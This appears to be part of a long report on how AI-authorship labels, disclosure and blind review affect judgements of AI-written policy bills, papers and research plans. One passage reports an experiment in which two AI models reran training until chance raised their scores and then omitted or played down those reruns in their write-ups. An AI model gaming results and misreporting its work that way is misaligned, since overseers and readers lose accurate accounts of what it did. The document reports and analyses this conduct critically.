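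Their theory is that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans at the task and don't think the task needs personal treatment. Where both conditions held, people favoured AI (d = 0.27), and elsewhere they favoured humans (d = −0.50). If responses follow a bell curve, a d of −0.50 means that a randomly chosen response to the human would be more favourable than a randomly chosen response to the AI about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no preference. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) says people tend to favour AI for fraud detection, but in therapy and job interviews they want a person who can see what is distinctive about them.

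A policy proposal has no obvious place in this scheme. A legislator might well trust an AI more than a colleague to project traffic volumes, since that is calculation and nobody needs to feel understood, but might want a flood plan to come from someone who has been in the town during a flood. The theory would then predict appreciation for some parts of a proposal and aversion to others, so a single label on the cover can't suit the whole document.

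Results also vary widely around the averages. According to the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, even where both conditions for appreciation hold, about 80% of comparable studies should find values between −0.14 and 0.67, so some would find aversion. The articles in the analysis, which the supplement lists, all date from 2000 to 2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of that period, so participants were mostly reacting to robots, screening software and forecasting formulas.

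*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results on consumers' responses to AI and found an average d of −0.21. Read the same way as before, this means the human would come out ahead about 56% of the time, a mild preference. Aversion was close to zero in the most recent years and smaller in more realistic studies. Both trends count against Rosário's prediction. The two meta-analyses disagree about robots, though. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for robots than for algorithms without a body, while Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to robots. Such finer breakdowns probably depend a lot on which studies the researchers included.

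### Labels on policy arguments

An AI label might matter less on a policy argument than on a bare forecast, because the argument comes with its reasons, while the forecast has to be taken on trust. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant rated their support, from 0 to 100, for one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes, then read a message in favour of it written by OpenAI's GPT-4o and rated the policy again. Everyone assigned to a policy read the same message, but one group was told that an expert AI model had written it, another that a human policy expert had, and a third was not told who wrote it.

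Support rose by 9.74 points on average. The rise was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human one and 0.11 points larger than with no label, but neither difference was statistically significant. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, so the lack of a significant difference wasn't because people ignored the label.

The study could still have missed a small real effect. The 95% confidence interval includes a reduction of up to 2.9 points under the AI label compared with the human expert label, or about 30% of the message's effect. When the researchers excluded participants who doubted the authorship they had been given, the estimated reduction was 1.8 points, just short of statistical significance. Older participants were an exception and moved about 3 points less under the AI label than under the human one. Legislators and board members tend to be older than people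 who answer online surveys, so this exception may matter more for them than for the public.

Gallegos and colleagues consider the unlabelled message the best comparison, because most proposed labelling laws would leave human text unlabelled. That is right for a text with no named author. But a bill carries its sponsor's name, so in Rosário's case the message labelled as human-written is the closer comparison, and the estimates from that comparison give less support to the claim that labels have no downside.

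*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used a better sample of 3,861 British adults, drawn from a panel that recruits at random from postal addresses. In mid-2024, they read an article on universal basic income laid out like a BBC News page. For about half of them, the article ended with an AI icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

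The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 on a five-point scale and interest in the policy by 0.096 on a four-point scale, but it had no significant effect on support for the policy. Wang and colleagues suggest that support depends on settled political views, which one label is unlikely to shift. Alternatively, the article may not have persuaded anyone, in which case the label had no persuasive effect to reduce. Wang and colleagues can't rule this out because they measured support only once and every participant read an article. Gallegos and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing policies on which few people had firm opinions and by measuring support twice.

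In the British experiment, half the participants first read a short, neutral note about what generative AI is and how news outlets use it. The researchers expected the note to make the label more damaging, but their estimates imply that the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.08 points among people who read the note and 0.24 points among those who didn't. At the time, 53% of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI. If unfamiliarity caused much of the accuracy penalty, the penalty should be smaller by now.

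Palmer and Spirling (2024) had online workers and a language model write arguments for and against positions in US politics, then asked other online workers which arguments were stronger. The judges preferred the human arguments when they knew who or what had written each one, but showed no such preference when they didn't know.

The difference from the other two experiments may come from the task. Palmer and Spirling's judges compared arguments with each other, whereas participants in the other experiments each read one text and gave their view of it. A slight dislike of AI can decide the choice between two about equally good arguments, but it might barely affect a rating out of 100. Consistent with this, Qin and colleagues found less appreciation of AI in studies where each participant responded to both the AI and the human. But comparison alone doesn't produce aversion. When Logg and colleagues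 let people choose an adviser for the weight-guessing task, 75% chose the algorithm over another participant.

A false human label may raise readers' ratings as well as avoid a penalty. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), participants rated AI-written advice higher when a label named a source other than AI than when there was no label (d = 0.42 for both overall quality and fit to the situation). Correct labels made little difference. If readers of policy behave like this, an author who declares AI authorship loses little compared with one who stays silent, but one who puts a human name on the work gains credit that the work wouldn't get by itself. Financial advice is personal, though, so it is one of the areas where people can be expected to most want a human.

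An AI label could help with hostile readers. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, describes research at Stanford's business school on AI-written political appeals and reports that people may find an argument more credible from an AI when they would have ignored it from a human. An opposition councillor might therefore read a chatbot's case for a measure with less suspicion than a rival's. But the measure would still need a sponsor, whose party membership could bring that suspicion back.

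### When the reader is also an AI

Some decision makers now have AI models read proposals for them, and these models react to labels too. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine learning conference that requires authors to state how they used AI. They replaced only that statement, with up to nine alternatives, and had six AI models rate the results on the conference's scale of 0 to 10, which produced 23,652 reviews. The table compares each kind of statement with one declaring no AI use. The ranges cover the models and two ways of prompting them, either for a rating alone or for a written review followed by a rating.

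| What the statement declared | Change in average rating | Models with a significant drop |
|---|---|---|
| Help with grammar and polishing | −0.07 to +0.13 | 0 of 6 |
| Help with code and editing | −0.03 to +0.09 | 0 of 4 |
| Help with research, including design and interpretation of results | −0.05 to +0.05 | 0 of 4 |
| An AI agent planned and ran the experiments and drafted the text, and the authors reviewed each step | −0.48 to +0.03 | 3 of 6 |
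| AI did all the work | −4.12 to −0.22 | 6 of 6 |

A disclosure penalty is the loss of trust or rated quality that follows when an author admits using AI. Here the penalty began when the AI did the research largely by itself. An AI that interprets a study's results is already an author in the sense that it contributes to the substance, but the models didn't penalize this as long as the authors said they had verified the work. Leysen and colleagues cite research that found a similar pattern in human readers, who discount AI-generated writing more than AI-edited writing. In that research, the words "AI-generated" do harm mainly when people take them to mean full automation.

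The last row is hard to interpret because the statement that AI did all the work was also the only statement of AI use in which the authors didn't take responsibility for the content. The models may have been reacting to that as much as to the use of AI. A funder would also have good reason to mark down an application that nobody took responsibility for. The size of the drop also depended heavily on how the model was asked for its rating. The drop of 4.12 points came from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash when it gave only a rating, and it shrank to 0.51 when the model had to write a review first.

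Leysen and colleagues also simulated a conference that accepts the best-rated 27.4% of papers. They switched one accepted paper at a time to the statement about an AI agent. A second review can lead to a rejection even without the statement, so they subtracted the rejections expected from that alone. For the models with a significant penalty, the statement led to the rejection of a further 8 to 18% of the accepted papers. Many papers were so close to the cutoff that losing a fraction of a point was enough to get them rejected.

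They call this a bias because the papers were identical and the models marked them down without checking any code or data. That goes a bit too far, since a paper's origin can be fair evidence about experiments the reviewer hasn't checked. The study didn't measure how often papers of each kind turn out to be wrong, so we can't tell whether a penalty of 0.48 points is too large, too small or about right. The American experiment has the same limitation. If AI-written advocacy is less accurate than human advocacy, readers who believed the label but made no allowance for it were too trusting.

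They suggest that a conference can require the statement without showing it to the AI that rates the paper. This is sensible whichever view is correct, and a person who wants to know where to look for errors can still read the statement.

### From survey participants to legislators, funders and boards

Almost everyone in the experiments on policy arguments was a member of the public with nothing at stake. A councillor has more reason to read a bill carefully, and careful readers should depend less on the label. But a councillor also has to defend the vote in public, which nobody in these experiments had to do. A politician who thought an AI-written bill was good could still reject it just to avoid having to defend backing it.

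There is a little evidence about experts. Logg and colleagues repeated the weight-guessing task with 301 members of the public and 70 US national security professionals, and added three forecasts, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. The public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people. The professionals largely disregarded both, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. Experienced officials may therefore be just as hard to persuade with a consultant's proposal as with an AI's.

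Experts who work with AI may not mind the label. Leysen and colleagues describe a study in which machine learning experts read three versions of a paper's abstract: one written by people, one generated by a language model, and one edited by a language model. Experts who knew which version was which rated all three higher than those who had to guess, and most often chose the edited one. Both groups of experts differ considerably from the members of a city council or company board.

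The harm from an AI label also depends on the kind of decision, and a scientist competing for a grant has more reason to fear one than a politician proposing a popular bill. Suppose a funder accepts the top 20% of applications, and a label lowers an application's score by 0.21 standard deviations, the average in the meta-analysis by Zehnle and colleagues. If scores follow a bell curve, an average applicant's chance of success falls by a quarter, from 20% to about 15%, even though most people would not notice so small an effect in their own judgement. In a yes-or-no vote on a popular bill, the same effect would not change the result. Rosário's bill passed unanimously, so it could have lost many votes and still become law.

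The evidence above doesn't quite address Rosário's claim that the council wouldn't have taken the bill to a vote. The experiments on policy messages measured what people thought of a text after reading it. Participants had agreed to read whatever the researchers gave them, and in the British study the label came at the end of the article. A committee chair choosing which bills to schedule, or a programme officer with 300 applications, may see the label first and read no further, like the LessWrong reader who mostly skips the AI sections of posts. Experiments that require everyone to read the text can't detect this.

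The claim that decision makers won't consider a proposal labelled as AI-written is therefore weaker than its supporters think, but it hasn't been refuted. Once people read an AI's argument for a policy, the label seems to make it only slightly less persuasive, and even in Porto Alegre the council president dropped his objection within a day. The claim is more plausible where many proposals compete for a few places, or where someone can reject a proposal without reading it.

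The label's effect also depends on its content. The results from the AI reviewers suggest that "written by ChatGPT" alone would have hurt Rosário's bill much more than a statement that a chatbot had suggested the 30-day deadline and that he had checked it with DMAE and took responsibility for it.

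## How AI proposals fare when reviewers do not know the author

Experiments on labels show how readers react when they learn that an AI wrote something, but not whether the work deserved a better or worse rating. Blind comparisons come closer to showing that, because reviewers score AI and human work together without knowing which is which. A dislike of AI can't affect the scores unless reviewers guess who wrote what. If experts rate the two equally, Rosário seems to have a good defence, since his colleagues judged his bill on its content and apparently needed nothing else. The strength of that defence depends on how much reviewers can learn from the content alone.

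### What a blind comparison measures

Reviewers in a blind comparison can score only what they notice on the page. Their scores therefore don't measure s, the share of a source's arguments that are sound. They measure how often its arguments pass, which also depends on the earlier formula's a and b (the chances that a sound one and an unsound one pass):

P(passes) = s·a + (1 − s)·b

Two sources can have the same pass rate for different reasons. Suppose half of the experts' proposals are sound, and reviewers pass 95% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. The experts' pass rate is then 57.5%. An AI whose proposals are sound only 30% of the time would have about the same pass rate if reviewers passed 95% of its sound proposals and 41% of its unsound ones, perhaps because the unsound ones are better written than the experts'. But 83% of the experts' successful proposals would be sound,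 compared with about half of the AI's.

If reviewers who don't know the author rate AI and human proposals equally, this shows that the proposals are equally good only if the reviewers are as good at catching bad AI proposals as bad human ones. Checking that requires evidence the reviewers didn't have, such as the code behind a paper or the results of carrying out a plan.

### The AI Scientist at a workshop

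In 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic collaborators submitted three papers written entirely by an AI system to a workshop at ICLR, a machine learning conference. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes the system, called The AI Scientist. It proposes research ideas, discards those that closely resemble existing work, writes and runs code for the experiments, and drafts a paper from its notes and plots. The researchers gave it only the workshop's broad theme, which was the limitations of deep learning, including ideas that hadn't worked.

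The workshop's reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones. They gave one of the three AI papers scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. That paper's average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and Sakana AI says it scored higher than 55% of the human-authored papers. The other two AI papers scored below the threshold. The successful paper proposed a change to how neural networks train, meant to help them handle new combinations of familiar parts, and reported that the change didn't work.

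The workshop never formally accepted the paper, because the team withdrew it before the organisers made a final decision. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that the organisers could in theory have rejected it. According to Lu and colleagues, the organisers said they would very likely have accepted it.

This was a fairly easy test, since the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If three typical submissions each had a 70% chance, the probability that at least one would get in was 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. The researchers had also chosen what to submit. According to *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), the technical report on the system, they picked three of about 40 ideas it generated, ran the system several times on each, and submitted the best resulting paper for each idea without editing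 it. They compare this to a professor deciding which students' work is ready for review, and say they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that passed review, not how often it would. A decision maker needs to know how often AI papers pass, because the next one may arrive without this kind of screening.

The team also examined the successful paper and its code, and found several faults:

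- About 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets. A network can do well on questions it has already seen without learning to handle new ones, so the overlap could hide a real benefit from the method that the paper declared a failure.
- Readers could easily think that the method acted on the network's hidden states (its internal memory) when it acted on the embeddings, the numbers that represent each piece of input.
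- One caption misinterpreted a graph, and another figure contradicted a claim in the text.
- The paper credited a textbook for the type of network it studied, instead of the two researchers who introduced it in 1997.

The workshop's reviewers had other complaints, such as the use of only one type of network and only artificial arithmetic problems. All three also wanted a better explanation of why penalising changes between successive hidden states should help. If the technical report summarises their comments accurately, the unclear description probably misled them. The complaints in that summary don't include the data overlap, which the team found by examining the code. The team still judged the paper technically sound and a borderline accept for the workshop, which seems generous given how much of the test data was also in the training data.

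ICLR's leadership and the workshop's organisers consented to this test, and a university ethics board approved it. Reviewers could decline to review papers that might be AI-generated, and the team agreed in advance to withdraw any AI-generated paper that passed review. These conditions made the test blind review rather than concealment like Rosário's, so it should not serve as a precedent for submitting AI papers unannounced. Sakana AI favours as much transparency as possible about AI-generated research, but leaves open whether reviewers should judge the science before learning its origin.

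AI research has advanced a long way since then. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's researchers use the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model throughout their development cycle, and that Anthropic says people there make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an assessment by the AI evaluation organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. A current system would very probably do better at the same workshop, and reviewers might find its faults harder to spot.

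### Research plans in physics and cosmology

Funders usually have to judge a plan before there is any code or data to examine. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human plans for eight projects. An expert supplied each project's title, background and goal. A researcher who worked on the topic then wrote a one-page plan, as did three AI models from mid-2025: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. Four faculty members and senior postdocs scored all 32 plans from 1 to 5 on four aspects without knowing who or what had written each. Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, also scored the plans blind.

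The human reviewers gave the human plans an average of 3.52 and the AI plans 3.51. The AI reviewers gave the human plans an average of 3.53 but the AI plans 4.44. The table breaks these averages down, combining the three AI authors and the two AI reviewers.

| Aspect | AI plans, human reviewers | Human plans, human reviewers | AI plans, AI reviewers | Human plans, AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
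| Clarity and structure | 3.77 | 3.69 | 4.92 | 3.75 |
| Fit of methods to the goal | 3.46 | 3.72 | 4.60 | 3.94 |
| Resources and tools | 3.55 | 3.38 | 4.35 | 3.19 |
| Feasibility, timeline and risk | 3.24 | 3.31 | 3.88 | 3.25 |

Both kinds of reviewer gave the AI plans their lowest scores for feasibility. Liu and colleagues link this to round-number timelines and overambitious scope. But the human reviewers also scored the experts' plans lowest on feasibility, and their feasibility scores for the AI and expert plans differed by only 0.07 points. It is hard to show in under 300 words that a project will finish on time, and hard for a reviewer to tell from so short a plan that it won't.

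Although the average scores were equal, human reviewers preferred the expert's plan in five of the eight projects. The AI plans did best where the expert had written a poor one, especially for a gravitational-wave project whose human plan scored 2.4. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between the human plan's score and the AI plans' lead over it. Part of this correlation comes from subtracting the human score to calculate the lead, so AI plans of constant quality would give a correlation of exactly −1. The result mostly means that the AI plans were consistently middling while the experts' plans varied in quality. This helps researchers who have good projects but write bad plans, though it makes it harder for funders to use bad plans to spot careless applicants.

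This study can't show that the two kinds of plan are equally good. Scores typically varied by about half a point between projects, so with only eight projects, a real difference of a few tenths of a point could easily go unnoticed. The four human reviewers were among the paper's authors and often disagreed with each other. The experts also supplied every idea and goal, so the AI only had to work out the methods and timetable.

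The review was also not completely blind in practice. The human reviewers correctly identified 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones, with individual accuracy ranging from 59% to 88%. They suspected AI when a plan looked "too clean", had a rigid five-step structure or cited nothing, and suspected a human author when it cited specific papers or used jargon such as "donuts" and "blobs". A reviewer who disliked AI could therefore still have given many of the AI plans lower scores. If any did, the AI plans deserved a score slightly above 3.51.

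### When the blind reviewer is an AI

The AI reviewers preferred the AI plans in all eight projects. Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro correctly identified the origin of all 32 plans, so they might have recognised text like their own. But a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, failed to identify a third of the AI plans and still scored AI plans higher, at 4.24 against 3.72. Asking a model to rate the plans before guessing their origin made no real difference, and neither main AI reviewer favoured its own developer's model. A general preference for the way AI models write explains these results better than a bias towards other AIs.

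Liu and colleagues call AI reviewers' preference for AI plans a bias because human reviewers didn't share it. But human reviewers can also misjudge a plan's quality, and the AI reviewers may have applied the scoring guide more literally. Under the guide, plans earn top marks if they specify their data, software and computing needs and address risks. The AI plans had exhaustive lists of tools and a standard step for reducing risk, but human reviewers complained that some of the tools were irrelevant or nonsensical. A reviewer who gives credit for having a list will score such a plan higher than a reviewer who checks whether the project needs the listed tools.

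In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, a 2026 position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Baumann, Pei and colleagues found that AI reviewers also give a paper a higher score after an AI has rewritten it, even though the rewriting adds no experiments and mostly changes the style. They accept that AI can make a paper more readable, but some of the more substantial changes in their test were interpretations that the experiments didn't support. They also found that AI reviewers agree with each other more than human reviewers do, so wording that appeals to one will probably appeal to others. Human reviewers make many mistakes too, but their mistakes differ and partly cancel out.

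Lu and colleagues are more confident in AI review. Their automated reviewer and human reviewers both scored 66% on a measure that averages accuracy on papers a conference accepted and accuracy on papers it rejected. The AI's score is for papers from 2025. The automated reviewer passed 52% of the rejected papers and turned down 17% of the accepted ones, while the human reviewers, at a different conference, passed 17% and turned down 52%. If rejection is even a rough sign that a paper is unsound, the automated reviewer passes unsound papers much more often than the human reviewers do (it has a much higher b). Lu and colleagues also used it to show that newer models write better papers. That is probably true, but some of the measured improvement could be in writing that appeals to an AI reviewer.

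These results seem to conflict with those of Leysen and colleagues, whose AI reviewers marked papers down when the authors declared that an AI had done nearly all the work. Together, the studies suggest that an AI reviewer may reward text because an AI wrote it but penalise the author for disclosing this. The studies used different models and different kinds of document, so the two effects can't be added together. But a funder that uses AI to sort applications could easily end up favouring applicants who let an AI write everything and don't disclose it.

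### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

Carrying out the proposals is the best way to find out what blind reviewers miss. Researchers at Stanford did this with ideas for research on language models. In the first stage, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), more than 100 specialists in natural language processing (the study of how computers handle human language) wrote ideas and reviewed human and AI ideas blind. They judged the AI's ideas significantly more novel and slightly less feasible than the human ones.

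In the second stage, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each received a random idea on a topic they had chosen, didn't know its origin, and couldn't change its central method. They spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and writing a short paper. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, again blind. Both sets of scores are out of 10:

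| Measure | AI ideas, before | Human ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.91 | 4.73 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 4.40 | 3.90 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.83 | 4.13 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 4.60 | 3.41 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before anyone tried them, but lower on every measure afterwards. Their overall score fell by 1.98 points, compared with 0.63 for the human ideas, and the difference in decline was statistically significant on all four measures. The human ideas' final lead is not statistically significant if each idea counts once. It is significant on most measures if every review counts separately, but four or five reviews of the same project aren't independent evidence about AI ideas in general. There is therefore good evidence that the AI ideas lost their advantage,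 but only weak evidence that they ended up worse than the human ideas.

The first reviewers, who saw only the proposals, often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an AI idea would be worth publishing if the experiments showed significant improvements. The second reviewers could see whether the experiments had done so. They also noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods, unsuitable measures of success and high computing costs, which the first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

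AI ideas also tended to call for expensive work. One proposed having native speakers and cultural experts rate a model's answers, which was a major reason for its high excitement score. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers made this kind of substitution for six AI ideas and no human ones. Leaving those six out didn't change the conclusions, so the substitutions explain only a little of the fall in scores. The problem is familiar in proposals, because proposers can promise a thorough evaluation without having to carry it out.

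The researchers spent less time on the AI ideas, 94 hours on average against 113 for the human ideas, but they do not seem to have done worse work on them. Reviewers gave the code the same average score in both groups and thought the projects followed the original ideas about equally well. A bigger limitation is that the AI ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and were confined to new ways of prompting language models. Scores for a 2026 model's ideas might drop much less.

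The study also casts doubt on reviewers' judgments of proposals in general, because scores before and after the work were only weakly correlated in most cases. For the AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative, meaning that ideas rated more exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting afterward. Si and colleagues let the participants publish their projects if they disclosed whether the idea had come from an AI or a person.

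### What a write-up leaves out

Carrying out a proposal reveals some of its faults, but a reader who sees only the final write-up can still miss how the author got the results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises one example, an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. The group asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new technique for the later stages of training a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. The group compared the results with a technique from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen.

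On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain. It also made training much slower, and after the researchers adjusted for that and excluded gains outside the task's scope, the figure was 15%. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance, but both models reported inflated results. When they couldn't make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model), but in its write-up it mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measures. Sol didn't mention its reruns in its write-up.

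The write-ups also overstated how new the methods were. They explained the mechanisms in detail without making clear that these did little, and they barely acknowledged the existing work that the models' reasoning showed they had drawn on. Owen and Bye say these descriptions weren't directly untrue, so a blind reviewer who checked each sentence might have found little to correct. The omissions resemble submitting the best of ten arguments, except that the AI made the selection and the person submitting the paper might not have known.

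Human researchers also rerun experiments until they get the result they want, and blind reviewers miss that too, but the researchers rarely write down that they are doing it. Epoch AI's researchers could read transcripts in which both models recognised that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores. The record of how a document was produced (its provenance) can therefore be more complete for AI work than for human work, but it is useful only if the author keeps it and someone reads it.

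Other evidence suggests that such problems are common. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) describes an assessment of 135 AI-generated papers in which 114 had integrity defects and none met all the criteria scientists had set. We can't tell from that count how many human papers would fail the same inspection. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that an automated reviewer "cannot be trusted in isolation", and that examining a project's artifacts along with its paper exposed three kinds of failure.

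*Nature*'s AI Scientist paper calls blind peer review perhaps the "ultimate and fairest test" of an AI's research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) disagrees, arguing that peer review is overstretched, partly random and often poor. It instead gives an AI agent the central question of a good unpublished paper and has that paper's authors grade the result. In two such trials, agents did all the engineering without human help over six days but made no substantial progress on the question, and the graders firmly rejected both papers. The graders knew exactly what a good answer looked like, but they presumably also knew that an AI had written the papers, so this method brings back the label effect that blind review removes. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* calls the findings tentative and acknowledges that the researchers' known position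 in the debate about AI progress could have influenced the work.

### How much blind success counts for

The success of AI proposals in blind review is good evidence against rejecting them unread. In the physics study and the first Stanford study, experts rated AI work about as highly as human work, or higher, when they didn't know which was which. A programme officer who rejects every application labelled as AI-written would therefore lose many that, without the label, he or she would have rated as highly as the rest.

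It is much weaker evidence that a proposal's origin doesn't matter. In the Stanford experiment, the AI ideas' overall score fell by about 1.3 points more than the human ideas' did after the ideas were carried out. A funder that knew this and knew which ideas were the AI's would have had reason to subtract about that much from their scores, even after reading every proposal carefully. This would have reversed the ranking, because the AI ideas initially led by only 0.8 points. The right adjustment for a current model could be smaller, or zero, but someone would have to carry out its ideas to find out. Funding decisions, such as those of the US National Institutes of Health, are also judgements of proposals and don't show whether the projects worked.

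A good blind score for a research plan or a new policy, unlike one for a mathematical counterexample, shows only that the idea is worth trying, preferably on a small scale first. In Porto Alegre, a month's trial in one district would have tested the 30-day deadline better than the council's vote did.

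## Why authors stay silent, and how much undisclosed AI text gets through

An author may have reason to hide AI's role even in a good proposal, because people who learn about it judge the author as well as the text, and they seem to judge the author more harshly. When experts don't know who wrote a proposal, they often rate AI work about as highly as human work.

### What disclosure costs an author

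*The transparency dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. In every experiment, participants trusted people or organisations that disclosed using AI less than those that didn't. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives the drop in trust for three cases. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had graded with AI, investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

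Trust fell even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed its output. It also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, so requiring everyone to disclose wouldn't by itself prevent the loss of trust. Participants who liked technology or thought AI was accurate reacted less strongly, but frequent AI users still trusted others less for using it.

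Glessmer (2025), an academic who blogs about teaching, quotes the paper as finding that people trust someone who discloses AI help even less than an AI doing the same task alone, so a dislike of algorithms alone doesn't explain the penalty. Students also trusted a teacher less for grading with AI than for grading with a teaching assistant. This makes the comparison with ghostwriters a weaker guide to how colleagues will react. Councillors who don't mind that assistants draft bills may still think less of a colleague who used a chatbot.

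*The transparency dilemma* explains the penalty by legitimacy, the sense that someone is doing a job properly. In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann tried to identify what seems improper. They first asked people why they objected to a manager using ChatGPT to screen job applicants. Some said it wasn't common practice, some that the manager was "taking the easy route", and some that it was insincere. Then 94 people read a letter in which a warehouse's managing director dismissed a worker. Those who saw that ChatGPT had drafted it gave the director an average trust score of 2.38, which was 15% lower than the 2.81 from those who saw no mention of AI (Cohen's d = 0.46).

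Schilke and Reimann think disclosure lowers trust because using AI looks unusual, which makes the user seem less committed and less authentic. The experiment is good evidence that disclosure lowered trust, but weaker evidence for this explanation, because participants rated all these qualities in one questionnaire after reading the letter. A dismissal is also something people especially want a human to take trouble over. If the reaction starts because AI use looks unusual, the loss of trust should shrink as AI use becomes ordinary. Schilke and Reimann say it may, though the reactions of frequent users suggest that familiarity alone won't be enough.

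Trust fell most when a third party exposed the AI use, for example with an AI detector, a program that estimates whether a text was machine-written. Rosário revealed his AI use himself, and some colleagues still accused him of lying. The experiments on policy arguments could easily have missed this loss of trust because they asked whether readers agreed with a message, and a reader can agree with a proposal while trusting its sponsor less.

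### Essays, manuscripts and news

Researchers who disclose AI use in their papers face a similar penalty, though the evidence is less direct than some accounts imply. BaHammam (2025) writes in *The Transparency Paradox*, an editorial in a sleep research journal, that revealing AI assistance lowers the perceived quality of manuscripts by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. That number comes from an experiment by Li, Liang and colleagues, *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024), in which people rated argumentative essays, not scientific manuscripts.

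According to BaHammam, the penalty was again larger for AI drafting than for AI editing, and disclosure made an essay less likely to rank among the best. Readers who were confident in their own writing, as senior reviewers and panel members probably are, marked disclosed work down, while less confident readers barely changed their ratings. Li and colleagues also found that disclosure often made readers disagree more about the same text, so an author who discloses faces a less predictable rating as well as a lower one on average.

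In news, the penalty depended on how much the disclosure revealed. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that a detailed account of AI use lowered readers' trust and their willingness to subscribe, while a one-line disclosure left both about the same as no disclosure. Readers also checked sources least with no disclosure, more with one line, and most with the detailed account. That extra checking is a drawback for publishers but the main reason for decision makers to want disclosure, so a policy that removed the penalty entirely might also remove much of the benefit.

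### How many authors disclose

Very few published papers disclose AI use. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed AI help with the writing. Smaller studies have found higher rates. One, by Jonah Barrett, Richard Heng and Jordan Perchik, looked at radiology papers and is described on a University of Alabama at Birmingham page (UAB, 2025). Another, *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* (Ans, Maggio and colleagues, 2026), covered the first half of 2025. A third, *Lexical Diffusion*, examined one ophthalmology journal from January 2024 to May 2026.

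| Study | Field | Papers with a disclosure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | Many fields | 76 of 75,172 | 0.1% |
| UAB | Radiology | 34 of 1,998 | 1.7% |
| Ans and colleagues | Medical education | 51 of 2,046 | 2.5% |
| *Lexical Diffusion* | Ophthalmology | 28 of 633 | 4.4% |

These rates are far below the 62% of researchers who say they have used AI at some point in research and publication, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use* (2026). But the lowest figure probably understates how often authors who use AI disclose it. Some of the papers that He and Bu searched came out in early 2023, so their authors would have finished writing before ChatGPT existed. By the first quarter of 2025 the rate had risen to 0.43%. He and Bu also searched methods sections and acknowledgements, but some journals ask for the statement just before the references, in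 a cover letter or on a submission form.

He and Bu also estimated how much AI text the papers contained, and concluded that one in 40 papers with signs of AI use disclosed it. With a disclosure rate of 0.43%, that ratio implies AI content of about 17%. The ratio is only a rough guide to how many authors stayed silent, because it compares a share of text with a share of papers. The method also can't distinguish polishing the language from writing the substance.

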